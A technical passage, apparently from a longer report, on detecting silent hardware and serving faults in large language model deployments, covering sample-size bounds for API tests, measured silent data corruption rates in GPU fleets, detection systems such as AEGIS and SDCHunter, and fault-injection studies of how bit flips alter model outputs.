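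Faults that affect every request are far easier to detect. When Kübler and colleagues served a 4-bit version of the 70B model on vLLM, its score fell from 57% to 18%. The same model files lost much less accuracy in a spot check on another engine, so the team suspects a bug in vLLM.

### The fewest requests any test could need

Even with better statistics, a test must send enough requests for the fault to be likely to affect at least one. If the fault affects each request with probability f, the probability that it affects none of n independent requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. When that happens, every reply comes from the healthy distribution P, and no analysis can distinguish the faulty service from a healthy one, even if the API returns full log-probabilities.

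Cai and Wu state the limit formally. For any test, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed faults add up to at least 1 − TV. Here TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the healthy and the faulty service give to any event. Cai and Wu also show that TV cannot exceed 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, however strange the affected replies look. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has

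power ≤ 5% + 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 80% power, (1 − f)ⁿ must be no more than 0.25. At f = 0.8%, this takes at least 173 requests. A slightly more careful argument raises the minimum to 194, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm at most 5% of the time when none of its requests are affected.

An ideal check comes close to this limit. If the fault leaves an unmistakable symptom on every reply it affects, and healthy replies never show that symptom, the tester needs only one affected reply. Sending 201 requests gives an 80% chance of receiving one.

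| Affected share | Average score | Ideal symptom check | Lower bound for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | about 490,000 | 201 | 173 |
| 16% | about 1,270 | 10 | 8 |
| 100% | 36 | 1 | 1 |

The gap also widens as faults become rarer, because the number of requests needed grows as 1/f² for the average-score test but only as 1/f for the ideal check. On Vertex AI, where misrouting stayed below 0.0004%, the bound for the ideal check is about 350,000 requests, while the average-score test would need about two trillion.

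### Why an average wastes the evidence

About 3,930 of the 490,000 questions reach the fault. Most of them get the same score as they would from a healthy service, so the fault adds only about 790 wrong answers. A healthy service would give about 98,000 wrong answers in a run of that length, and that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 280. The tester needs all 490,000 questions to distinguish the extra 790 from chance variation. In a run of 201 questions, the fault would add, on average, a third of a wrong answer to the 40 expected from a healthy service.

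A check for Thai characters in English answers avoids this problem, because healthy replies contain almost none. But real symptoms are less clear-cut than the ideal one. If the symptom appears in only one affected reply in ten, the tester needs about 2,000 requests at f = 0.8%. If it appears in every affected reply but also in 1% of healthy ones, a single sighting is not enough to show a fault, so the tester has to count sightings and needs about 1,500 requests. Both figures are hundreds of times smaller than 490,000, but the tester has to know what symptom to look for.

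*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies what to do without that knowledge. In its basic model, most observations have scores that follow a standard normal distribution, while a small fraction, the affected ones, have scores from a normal distribution with a higher mean. When that fraction is small enough, its effect disappears in any sum or average, and the evidence is in the most extreme scores. It is often best to look at scores above the typical affected score, because unaffected scores become rare there much faster than affected ones.

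Suppose a tester scores how surprising each reply is, and affected replies score three standard deviations above healthy ones on average. If the fault affects 0.8% of replies (f = 0.8%), the tester needs about 14,000 requests to detect it from the average score. Checking for any single score more than four standard deviations above the healthy average takes about 1,240 requests, even though only one affected reply in six scores that high.

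Donoho and Jin's procedure, *higher criticism*, tries many cutoffs, so the tester does not have to choose one. At each cutoff, it compares the number of scores beyond it with the number expected by chance, and it takes the largest standardized excess. Donoho and Jin prove that for large samples this detects a fault whenever the best possible test could, even if the tester does not know the share of scores affected or the size of the shift. Every method fails when the affected share and the shift are too small. The theory also assumes that the tester knows the distribution of healthy scores, including its extreme tail, which is hard to establish for a commercial API.

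Tests that compare whole replies can also miss a rare fault because they average over many replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that pass/fail scoring can give the same result for two services whose replies differ. They estimate a distance between two sets of replies, based on the average similarity of pairs. In the mixture model, the squared distance is proportional to f². If the fault affects 0.8% of requests (f = 0.8%), the squared distance is 0.0064% of what it would be if the fault affected every request.

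### When the assumptions fail

All these numbers depend on the assumption that each request has the same independent chance of meeting the fault. Sticky routing breaks this assumption because each conversation tests only one routing decision. With 20 questions in each conversation, an ideal symptom check at f = 0.8% would need 201 conversations, or about 4,000 requests. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), on audits of the brands that language models recommend, notes more generally that repeated queries to one model are dependent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of queries. In the worst case, a router always sends a tester's account to healthy servers, and no number of requests would meet the fault.

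Test requests can also depend on each other through the cache, because an error in one shared block can affect every repetition of a prompt.

When a fault depends on load, the share of requests it affects varies by hour. Suppose a fault affects 16% of requests, but only during one hour a day. A tester who runs the benchmark in that hour needs about 1,270 questions to detect it, while one who spreads the questions evenly over the day faces an average share of 0.67% and needs about 700,000. A fault that occurs only at certain batch sizes may be frequent in production but absent from a test run at a quiet time. The affected share f is then zero, and the test's power is at most 5%, the false-alarm rate, however many requests it sends.

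The choice of test questions has a similar effect. NIST's AI 800-3 report on evaluation statistics distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A fixed set is more sensitive to changes, but a perfect result on it may reveal little about how the system handles other inputs, such as very long prompts.

The example also assumed a baseline of exactly 80%. If the true healthy accuracy drifts by 0.16 points, the drift is as large as the drop caused by the fault. Kübler and colleagues saw the score on one small benchmark rise by 0.53 points when they moved a model from H100 to A100 chips. The move should not affect quality, and they attribute the rise to chance. A long enough test will detect even tiny differences between two healthy configurations, and the tester then has to decide whether a real difference is a fault.

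Continuous monitoring repeats the test, which makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour has a 71% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a day with no fault. A stricter threshold for each test can bring the daily rate back to 5%, but each test then needs about twice as many questions. The same problem arises when a tester watches many models or benchmarks at once. In one public leaderboard that *evalci* re-analysed, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

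### Faults out of reach and faults that a better test would find

API-level evaluations cannot detect some faults. A masked fault does not change the output, even if the chip is failing. Other faults are too rare, such as the one-in-a-billion mistake that worries Cloudflare, for which the bound is about 1.4 billion requests. Testers also cannot detect a fault that occurs only under conditions they cannot create, although the operator may be able to create them.

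Tests miss other faults only because they are poorly designed. The stray characters in Claude's answers were a distinctive symptom, and a simple check of enough replies from the affected servers would have found them. It is less clear how easily a test could have detected the misrouting. At f = 0.8%, a few hundred requests could be enough under the bound, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the misrouted replies had a recognizable symptom or were just somewhat worse. If they were just worse, a tester would need tens or hundreds of thousands of questions, or some way to send them directly to the suspect servers.

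Bajaj (2026) draws a related distinction between two kinds of *evaluation blindness*, in which a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is *incidental* if some available signal would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the measurement, and *structural* if no function of the available signals could reveal it. An operator can address incidental blindness by building a monitor from existing signals, but structural blindness requires a new kind of signal.

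The classification depends on whose signals count as available. Zhipu, for example, noticed its cache fault through the acceptance rate, which its customers could not see. Bajaj also treats detectability as a yes-or-no property regardless of the number of requests, but a fault at f = 0.8% may be undetectable with 1,000 benchmark questions and obvious with a million.

Bajaj also claims that standard error-rate monitoring is enough to detect infrastructure failures promptly. It works for the paper's main example, in which a server runs out of memory for its key-value cache and returns error codes within seconds. But Bajaj also counts requests that a router misclassifies under load as infrastructure failures. Anthropic's misrouted requests returned well-formed replies, and the company took weeks to find the cause. An error counter would also miss any wrong-output bugs in Liu and colleagues'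 sample that returned a normal success code.

The claim rests on only four real infrastructure failures in Bajaj's collection of 50 incidents, none of them silent. Even if half of all infrastructure failures were silent, a random sample of four would contain no silent ones about one time in 16. The incidents also came from public records such as court documents, company postmortems and press reports, where an outage is much more likely to appear than a small loss of accuracy, so the sample was not random. Error-rate monitoring is a sensible defence against loud faults, but it only measures whether a reply arrived, not whether it was right.

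## How often accelerators silently compute wrong results

The number of requests affected by hardware faults depends on how many chips in the fleet are defective and how often each one computes a wrong result. Operators have published figures for both, nearly all from training. The figures use different units, and confusing them can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Rates per device, per GPU-hour and per job

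Meta puts the rate of silent data corruption (SDC) at about one fault per thousand devices. Engineers had earlier reduced bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays to one per million devices, and Meta links the increase to denser silicon in accelerators. Meta does not say how it arrived at its figure or what period it covers, so the figure could mean that one device in a thousand is defective at any given moment, or that one in a thousand becomes defective within a year or over its working life.

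*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B. Its breakdown of causes, which Herault reproduces in a set of slides, attributes six of them (1.4%) to silent data corruption (SDC). The cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, so the rate was about one SDC interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta's researchers class SDC among the "suspected" hardware issues, and their count excludes any corruption that did not stop the job.

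Google reported that silent data corruption events occurred "every week or two" while it trained its Gemini models. Lockwood points out in *silent data corruption* that Google does not say exactly how it detects these events. A rate per job also depends on job size, so applying this one to another fleet requires knowing the number of chips.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger measurement, in which monitoring 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's LLM training confirmed 18 SDC incidents on 13 GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Since 35 million hours is about 4,000 years, roughly three GPUs in a thousand proved faulty per year of operation. Meta's one in a thousand is of the same order of magnitude if it covers about a year. All of these rates are probably underestimates, because every detection method misses some faults.

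*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports how often accelerators known to be defective produced incorrect outputs in thousands of training workloads with inserted checks. The median was 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or one about every 1,100 hours. This rate applies only to defective chips, and most chips in a fleet are healthy.

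| Source | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | SDC fault | about 1 per 1,000 devices, no period given |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | job interruption blamed on SDC | 1 per 3.5 million GPU-hours |
| Google, via Lockwood | SDC event | 1 every week or two per training job |
| Lei and colleagues | confirmed SDC incident | 1 per 1.9 million GPU-hours |
| *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* | wrong output from a defective chip | 1 per 1,100 chip-hours of checking |

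The rates may also change with each new kind of chip. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta engineers describe adding AMD's MI350X to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA GPUs. They had to resolve new failure modes, including SDC. The training-failure rate has since fallen by more than half from its peak, but they do not give a separate rate for SDC.

### How Meta searches its fleet

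Meta uses three tools to find defective machines, including Fleetscanner and Ripple. Fleetscanner runs targeted tests during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, which Meta admits may be too slow for some faults. Ripple runs tests that last milliseconds to seconds alongside normal workloads, so it covers the fleet in days. Both can miss a fault that their test inputs do not trigger.

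The third tool, Hardware Sentinel, analyses application exceptions instead of running tests, and looks for processor cores where the exceptions cluster abnormally. Meta says it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%, but does not define the measure. Nor does Meta publish overheads or false-alarm rates for any of the three tools.

The advantage may not extend to GPUs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, applied Hardware Sentinel to defective GPUs at ByteDance and detected only 17.5% of them. They argue that it is too late to detect the corruption by the time a GPU's logs show something abnormal.

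### Checking the arithmetic while a job runs

Lei and colleagues' figures come from AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training. A fast *sensor* flags suspicious results, and a slower *verifier* confirms or rejects them.

One type of sensor uses checksums. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying A by the row totals of B, 11 and 15, gives the same two sums with less arithmetic. If the chip had computed 51 instead of 50, the second row would have added up to 94, and the mismatch with 93 would have exposed the error.

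With real models, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Models usually train in bf16, whose rounding noise can hide a fault. But the matrix units of modern GPUs compute sums in fp32 before rounding to bf16, so AEGIS takes its totals from the fp32 values. In a test with artificial errors, checksums based on the bf16 results were only as reliable when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. AEGIS also adjusts its alarm threshold during the run, raising it after an alarm and lowering it after a period without alarms.

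Another type of sensor uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, training software discards some intermediate results and recomputes them in the *backward pass*, which calculates how to adjust the weights. If the software is deterministic, a healthy chip produces the same bits both times. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the original and recomputed results. These comparisons detected 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and related warnings detected six, partly because AEGIS ran checksums on only a sample of operations. A chip that made the same mistake twice would pass the comparison. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they saw were non-deterministic, but this sensor could not have detected deterministic ones.

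After a checksum alarm, the verifier repeats the suspicious part of the calculation while the GPU is otherwise idle and compares the results bit by bit. This filters out alarms caused by rounding, but a software bug can still cause a mismatch. One alarm came from a bug in the training framework that made a program write outside its assigned memory.

AEGIS slowed production jobs on around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, the average slowdown was about 1.6% to 2.4%, depending on how much of the matrix arithmetic the checksums covered.

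Engineers periodically replayed whole training tasks and analysed unexplained crashes to look for faults that AEGIS had missed. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not monitor. Lei and colleagues accept that both AEGIS and these checks may have missed other faults.

AEGIS also issues unconfirmed warnings when one GPU's checksum discrepancy is far larger than those of others doing the same work. Of the 21 it issued, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from one suspicious GPU on which existing diagnostic tools could not reproduce a fault. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms.

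Only three of the 18 confirmed incidents caused a visible training failure, such as a NaN loss, so a monitor that checked only for such failures would have missed the other 15. The faults were also hard to reproduce. On one defective GPU, engineers trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run diverged. Another faulty GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later.

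### Why SDCHunter replays the job that failed

Zheng and colleagues start with a training job that has already crashed or whose loss has jumped, when engineers need to find which of thousands of GPUs caused the problem. In one case, they ran a job ten times from the same saved state. The loss spiked in six runs, at different steps, and the other four looked normal. Engineers who see this usually suspect the software first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that does not exist.

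The usual hardware check is a stress test, which makes every GPU repeat a standard calculation such as a large matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues ran such tests on GPUs with confirmed silent data corruption (SDC) faults. The hardware vendor's tools detected 30% of them, and GPU-Burn, a popular stress test, detected 20%. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose corruption, detected 37.5%.

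Their study of 23 defective GPUs explains why a bad chip can pass:

- The faults depended on the operation. Matrix multiplication was where the first error appeared on only about 17% of the GPUs. Others first failed in attention, normalization or the routing of data between parts of the model.
- They depended on the number format. The team examined four GPUs with faults in matrix multiplication, and all four gave correct results in bf16 and fp16 but wrong ones in at least one other format.
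- They depended on the data. One GPU gave wrong fp32 results only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.
- Some were extremely rare. The share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% on the worst GPUs to one in 100 million.

A test that repeats one operation on artificial data for a fixed time covers very few of these conditions. The GPUs' health indicators did not help either, because clock frequencies, temperatures and error counts from the memory's error-correcting codes looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs.

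Zheng and colleagues therefore built SDCHunter to recreate the conditions of the failure. It reloads the last saved state and repeats the steps with the same model, data, kernels and order of communication. They decided against a smaller diagnostic model because it would use different kernels and values and might not trigger the fault. Detailed monitoring can also hide a fault. When they added it to two defective GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the work.

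Large training jobs run many copies of the model, each on a different part of the data. In the first of the replay's two phases, SDCHunter splits these copies into two halves and gives both the same data. Healthy halves should agree exactly, so it compares hashes, short codes computed from the values that pass between groups of GPUs. If the hashes differ and the faulty half is unclear, SDCHunter uses a third group of spare machines to determine which half is wrong. Engineers can then remove the suspicious machines and restart the job, usually within an hour.

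The second phase compares the suspicious machines with healthy ones layer by layer until it finds the first wrong value and the GPU that produced it. This takes less than another hour and does not delay the job.

Comparing internal values works better than watching the loss because errors appear much earlier in the internal values. For a fault visible in the loss at only one step in 10,000, the team estimates that ordinary replay would use about as much computation as three full training runs.

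The method only works if training is deterministic. ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the kernels and the order in which chips add up their results, even during normal training. The team measured that this changed training speed by less than 0.01%. SDCHunter itself added less than 4% overhead.

SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs in production when Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They report that it detects all confirmed defective GPUs, but those exclude any defective GPU that no method caught. Its 91% detection rate on artificial faults is probably a better estimate of how many it catches. They do not report a false-alarm rate. The method would fail if every group made the same error at once, which they consider unlikely.

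The 40 GPUs cannot be turned into a rate, because Zheng and colleagues do not say how many GPU-hours the count covers. SDCHunter runs only after someone notices a problem, but most of the AEGIS incidents caused no visible failure. The two systems may have caught some of the same GPUs, so their totals should not be added.

Chips can also become defective after they enter service. A quarter of the confirmed SDC cases appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months of deployment, another 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. According to the hardware vendor's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

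The two ByteDance teams disagree about whether memory can cause silent data corruption (SDC). Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error-correcting codes protect memory, but Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory flipped a single bit without triggering that protection.

### Training on machines known to be defective

The ByteDance studies focus on finding defective GPUs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measures how defective hardware affects a model during training. The Harvard and Amazon team obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests because of SDC. They paired each with a healthy node and ran the same training on both. A deterministic compiler ensured that healthy nodes produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the defective hardware.

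The researchers first compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block, the two main components of a model's layers, on a defective node with the correct output. After each comparison, they overwrote the defective node's values with the correct ones so that errors could not accumulate. Three nodes produced no errors here. On most of the others, the share of wrong values was tiny, but the worst node got 2.9% of the attention outputs wrong in the forward pass. At the worst moments, the wrong values on several nodes differed from the correct ones by more than 100 times the correct value on average.

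The next test let errors accumulate within a training step and measured their effect on the *gradients*, the numbers that determine how training changes the weights. At the worst step on the worst node, the error was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. On the other nodes it never exceeded 4%.

The final experiment let errors accumulate over a whole run, training a model with the Llama 3 8B architecture from scratch. The loss curves on all 15 defective nodes were nearly identical to the healthy node's, so an engineer watching only the loss would not have noticed a problem. But the models' weights drifted away from those of the model trained on the healthy node. On one defective node, this drift began only after 450 steps without errors.

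The team also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from defective nodes were about as accurate as those from the healthy node. On MathQA, the mathematics set, many of them answered more than a third of the questions differently from the healthy node's model, yet accuracy stayed between about 34% and 38%, compared with 37% for the healthy node. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy node changed 57% of the answers, so the changed answers on defective nodes did not indicate damage.

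On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the training loss jumped on three nodes. It recovered on two, but on the third the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong. An API-level evaluation would catch that model immediately. A model whose weights had only drifted would be much harder to detect, because every replica would serve the same weights and their outputs would match.

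Ma and colleagues also tried checksums, which raised frequent alarms on only one node. AEGIS had more success with a similar method, perhaps because it adjusts its threshold to the observed rounding noise, while Ma and colleagues used a fixed theoretical limit. Closer monitoring seemed to suppress the faults, as it did at ByteDance. One node rarely erred when Ma and colleagues compared every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared less often. They suspect that frequent comparisons left the accelerators less busy.

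All 15 nodes had failed stress tests, so the sample excludes faults that such tests miss. Each experiment also ran on a single node, whereas a large training job would mix that node's errors with correct results from thousands of healthy chips.

### What carries over to serving

Serving fleets will have defective chips too, because serving uses similar chips to training and runs the same forward pass. Meta warns that silent data corruption (SDC) in inference can affect thousands of users and bypass privacy or integrity policies. But no operator appears to have published an SDC rate for a fleet that serves LLMs. The effect of SDC on large-scale training and inference is "poorly understood", according to the abstract of an NVIDIA talk at the @Scale conference.

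The rate of silent errors could be higher or lower in serving than in training. Serving never runs the backward pass, and three of the 12 nodes on which Ma and colleagues found wrong block outputs had errors only in that pass. Lighter use might also wear chips out more slowly. But serving often uses different kernels and number formats, which could trigger faults that training does not.

Detection methods used in training carry over less well to serving. In training, engineers can watch the loss, return to a saved state, repeat a step and compare copies of the model that should agree exactly. A served reply has no loss curve, and the engine normally computes it only once. The fingerprint comparison that found most of the AEGIS incidents relies on recomputing intermediate results, which serving does not do. Checksums on matrix multiplications could still work. Exact replay is harder, because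 changing batches can alter the logits even on healthy chips.

Errors also have different consequences in training and serving. Training combines each error with much correct computation and can often recover in later steps. A serving error can directly spoil a customer's reply, but it does not change the model's weights.

By a rough calculation, an API-level evaluation would rarely encounter an error from a typical defective chip. Suppose one accelerator in a thousand is defective and gives a wrong result once in 1,100 hours. The fleet produces one wrong result per 1.1 million chip-hours. If a replica with eight chips completes one request per second, that is one wrong result in about 500 million requests. Even if each wrong result corrupted 50 replies in the same batch, a tester would need about 16 million requests for an 80% chance of receiving a corrupted one.

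If one replica in a thousand were as faulty as the worst node in Ma and colleagues' study, it might compute wrong values for nearly every request it received, and a tester would need only about 1,600 requests for an 80% chance of reaching it. But the cloud provider's stress tests had already caught that node, so the chips that are easiest to find through an API are probably also the easiest to find with hardware tests. Even after reaching a bad chip, a tester could detect the fault only if the wrong values changed the reply.

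## What injected hardware faults do to a model's answers

Researchers use *fault injection* to measure how often a wrong value inside a chip changes a model's reply. They run a healthy model, run it again with a deliberate error, and compare the two outputs. They know exactly when and where each fault occurred, unlike engineers searching a fleet for a defective chip.

### Two places to inject a fault

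*Instruction-level injection* flips bits while a GPU executes a program. Each instruction reads its inputs from registers, small storage slots beside the arithmetic units. A tool such as NVBitFI picks an instruction at random and flips one bit in one of its registers. The register may hold a number from the model's arithmetic or a memory address, so the fault can crash the program as well as corrupt a result. The method uses the GPU's real compiled kernels, but it is slow because a GPU executes trillions of instructions to summarize one passage of text.

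*Software-level injection* changes a model's numbers from within PyTorch, a library for running models. Researchers flip a bit in a stored weight to imitate a memory fault, or in an *activation* (an intermediate result) to imitate an arithmetic fault. This is fast enough to run whole benchmarks, but it leaves out wrong addresses and damaged instructions, so it misses most of the crashes that real faults would cause.

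Both methods start with a wrong bit and trace its effects, so they cannot show how often a physical defect produces such a bit, or whether the defect would corrupt many values at once.

### Most single flips change nothing

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults at the instruction level on an Nvidia A100. They tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters, two each from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks included sentence completion, school arithmetic and summarization. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight faults per run. Results were abnormal in 21.7% of runs with one fault and 85.6% of runs with eight.

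These two figures are what one would expect if the faults acted independently. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%. Each extra fault probably added another chance of hitting something important, without making the models more fragile.

The other 78.3% of single faults were masked. As the number of faults rose, crashes came to make up most of the abnormal runs. To study silent corruption separately, Chai and colleagues injected 3,000 single faults into each model and found 200 silent corruptions. The paper does not make clear whether 200 is the total or the number per model, so the rate of silent corruption was about 1% or 7%, respectively. Either rate suggests that crashes were more common than silent corruption even with a single fault. Any changed token counted as silent corruption, even if the answer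 was still right.

Crashes are common because GPUs use integer instructions to calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address often points outside the program's memory. Faults in floating-point instructions, which do most of the model's arithmetic, caused 59% of the silent corruptions. Of the 200 cases, 178 involved a wrong number and 22 involved a wrong but valid address. In one case, flipping the top exponent bit turned 0.2 into about 7 × 10³⁷.

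Many errors disappeared before they reached the model's final output. When a fault changed the output of an attention or feed-forward component, the final output was wrong only about 3% to 6% of the time. For layer normalization, which rescales values, the error rate was generally below 2%. The layer that produces the logits was the most sensitive, at over 18% in the smallest Qwen model, because little computation follows it that could cancel out an error.

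### Bits, layers and stages

Huang, Di and Li (2026) used software-level injection to study how errors spread in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 benchmarks in fp16, always choosing the most probable token. They flipped one bit per run and ran each question ten times under each condition. They separated the generation of the first token from the rest of prefill because the first token is often the whole answer to a multiple-choice question.

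The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Benchmark and fault | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, activation | 83.71 | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| BoolQ, weight | 83.71 | 82.05 | 83.12 | 83.71 |
| HumanEval, activation | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |
| HumanEval, weight | 42.43 | 38.23 | 37.43 | 41.85 |

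A later fault cannot affect a BoolQ answer, because the model has already given it. A program is many tokens long, so a later fault can still spoil it, but faults at most steps have little effect. In one arithmetic answer, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps and fell by up to 10% at two. They suspect that such steps produce tokens that the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in a calculation.

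Faults in weights did more damage than faults in activations on the programming tasks. A corrupted weight remains wrong for every later token, while a corrupted activation directly affects one pass, and the reply may continue normally if the model still picks the right token.

The largest average drop on any benchmark was about five points, even though every run contained a fault. That is a quarter of the drop assumed in the earlier sample-size example, so a test based on average scores would need roughly 16 times as many questions to detect it.

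Accuracy also depends heavily on which bit flips, which the average doesn't show. When the fault hit the top exponent bit, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell to 62.79%, while flips at other positions left it above 80%. Flipping that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary number by 65,536 in fp16 and by 2¹²⁸ in bf16, which has more exponent bits. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that bf16 was the most vulnerable format and quantized integers were the most robust.

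The last three or four of a model's roughly 30 layers were more sensitive to faults than the earlier ones, because fewer operations remained to correct an error. Within the last layer, faults did the most damage in the step that compresses a long list of intermediate values into a shorter one. A bit flip there reduced Phi's BoolQ score from 84% to about 77%, and DeepSeek's from 82% to 72%.

Other studies found different weak points. Chai and colleagues saw the highest error rate, nearly 30%, in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They used different models and counted changed outputs rather than lost accuracy. The ranking of sensitive parts depends on the model and the measure used, so an operator would have to test its own model before deciding which layers to protect.

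Bit flips in the key-value cache lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, by only 0.23 to 0.78 points on average. But the effect varied sharply by layer. Phi's accuracy was 82.50% with faults in one layer's cache and 73.33% with faults in the next layer's.

### One number, two flips

Changing one stored number can lead to quite different replies. For example, a model given the prompt "The capital of France is" might have only two possible next tokens, "Paris" with a logit of 3 and "Lyon" with a logit of 2. Part of Lyon's logit comes from multiplying a weight of 0.75 by an internal value of 1. In bf16, the weight is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, with exponent bits 01111110 and mantissa bits 1000000.

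Flipping the last mantissa bit changes the weight to 0.7539 and Lyon's logit to 2.0039. The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.7311 to 0.7303, and its log-probability moves by only 0.001. At temperature 0 the model still answers "Paris", and at temperature 1, fewer than one draw in a thousand changes. If the engine rounds the logits to bf16, where numbers just above 2 are about 0.016 apart, the difference disappears and an API test would not detect the fault.

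Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11111110 and the weight to about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Lyon's logit becomes enormous, and its probability is effectively 1. The next token is "Lyon", and the tokens after it depend on how long the fault lasts.

If the fault affected only a temporary copy of the weight, the next pass is correct, but the model continues from "Lyon" and may write a fluent sentence about that city. A tester would notice the error only if the test included the right answer, or if the API returned log-probabilities and the tester found the model's complete certainty suspicious.

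A flip in the stored weight affects every pass. The model outputs "Lyon" whenever the internal value is positive, whatever the question, and can't output it when the value is negative. The reply may repeat the word over and over, which a simple check would catch.

The request can also fail. If the internal value were 2 instead of 1, the product would exceed the largest number that bf16 or fp32 can represent and become infinity. To calculate probabilities, engines usually subtract the largest logit from every logit, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. An engine can return an error if it checks for NaN, but without that check it will pick a token from meaningless numbers.

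An error spreads further when the bit flip occurs earlier in the model. Yang traces a NaN through two matrix multiplications in *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models*. A NaN in a weight corrupts one value for every token in the prompt, and the next multiplication spreads it to all of their values. A NaN in an activation at first affects only one token's values, though attention can later carry the error to other tokens.

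### Garbled text and fluent mistakes

Yang gives an example of each kind of bad reply to the same arithmetic question. A bag holds 25 chocolate bars of 40 grams each and 80 candied apples of 20 grams each, so the contents weigh 2,600 grams. With one fault, the model returned a long row of exclamation marks. With another, it followed the same steps as the healthy model but wrote "5 bars" instead of 25 and got 1,800, and nothing in that reply suggests a hardware problem.

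Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, studied which kind of reply is more likely. They flipped randomly chosen bits in the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at rates from one bit in 10¹² to one in 10⁴. The models then answered competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024 and programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The team sorted the bad outputs into four types:

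- garbled or repeated tokens;
- a switch into another language;
- coherent text with faulty reasoning;
- a reply that stops too early.

At the lowest error rates, faulty reasoning was the most common type of corrupted output. In mathematics, language switches and early stops appeared as the rate rose, and garbled text was most common at the highest rates. In programming, faulty reasoning was most common up to a rate of one in 10⁹, and above that all the corrupted outputs were garbled.

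A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter has about 112 billion bits, so a rate of one flip in 10⁹ bits means about 112 simultaneous flips. Wen and colleagues give one in 10¹² to one in 10¹¹ as typical for data-centre memory with error correction, which means about one flip or none in the whole model. The fluent mistakes at low rates are therefore more relevant to an ordinary data centre than the garbled text at high rates. At the lowest rate, though, most trials with a model of this size would contain no flip, so some of the faulty reasoning may not have come from injected faults. These small models often fail competition problems even on working hardware.

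A language switch is a useful sign of a fault, but it does little to identify the cause. Huang and colleagues saw DeepSeek sometimes switch from English to Chinese during their experiments, and software faults at Anthropic and OpenAI had produced much the same symptom.

The type of task matters too, but the studies disagree about how. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that faults did more damage on tasks with more complex reasoning. Chai and colleagues found GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, relatively robust, with some models still right about 60% of the time after eight faults. But instruction-level injection is so slow that they used single questions the model always answered correctly without faults, which limits how far their result generalizes.

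### When the model acts on its own mistakes

Many models now run as *agents*, which call software tools, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent may recover from a fault or turn it into a wrong action. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one weight and left the fault in place for the whole task. Their 6,814 runs, some of them fault-free, used three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters.

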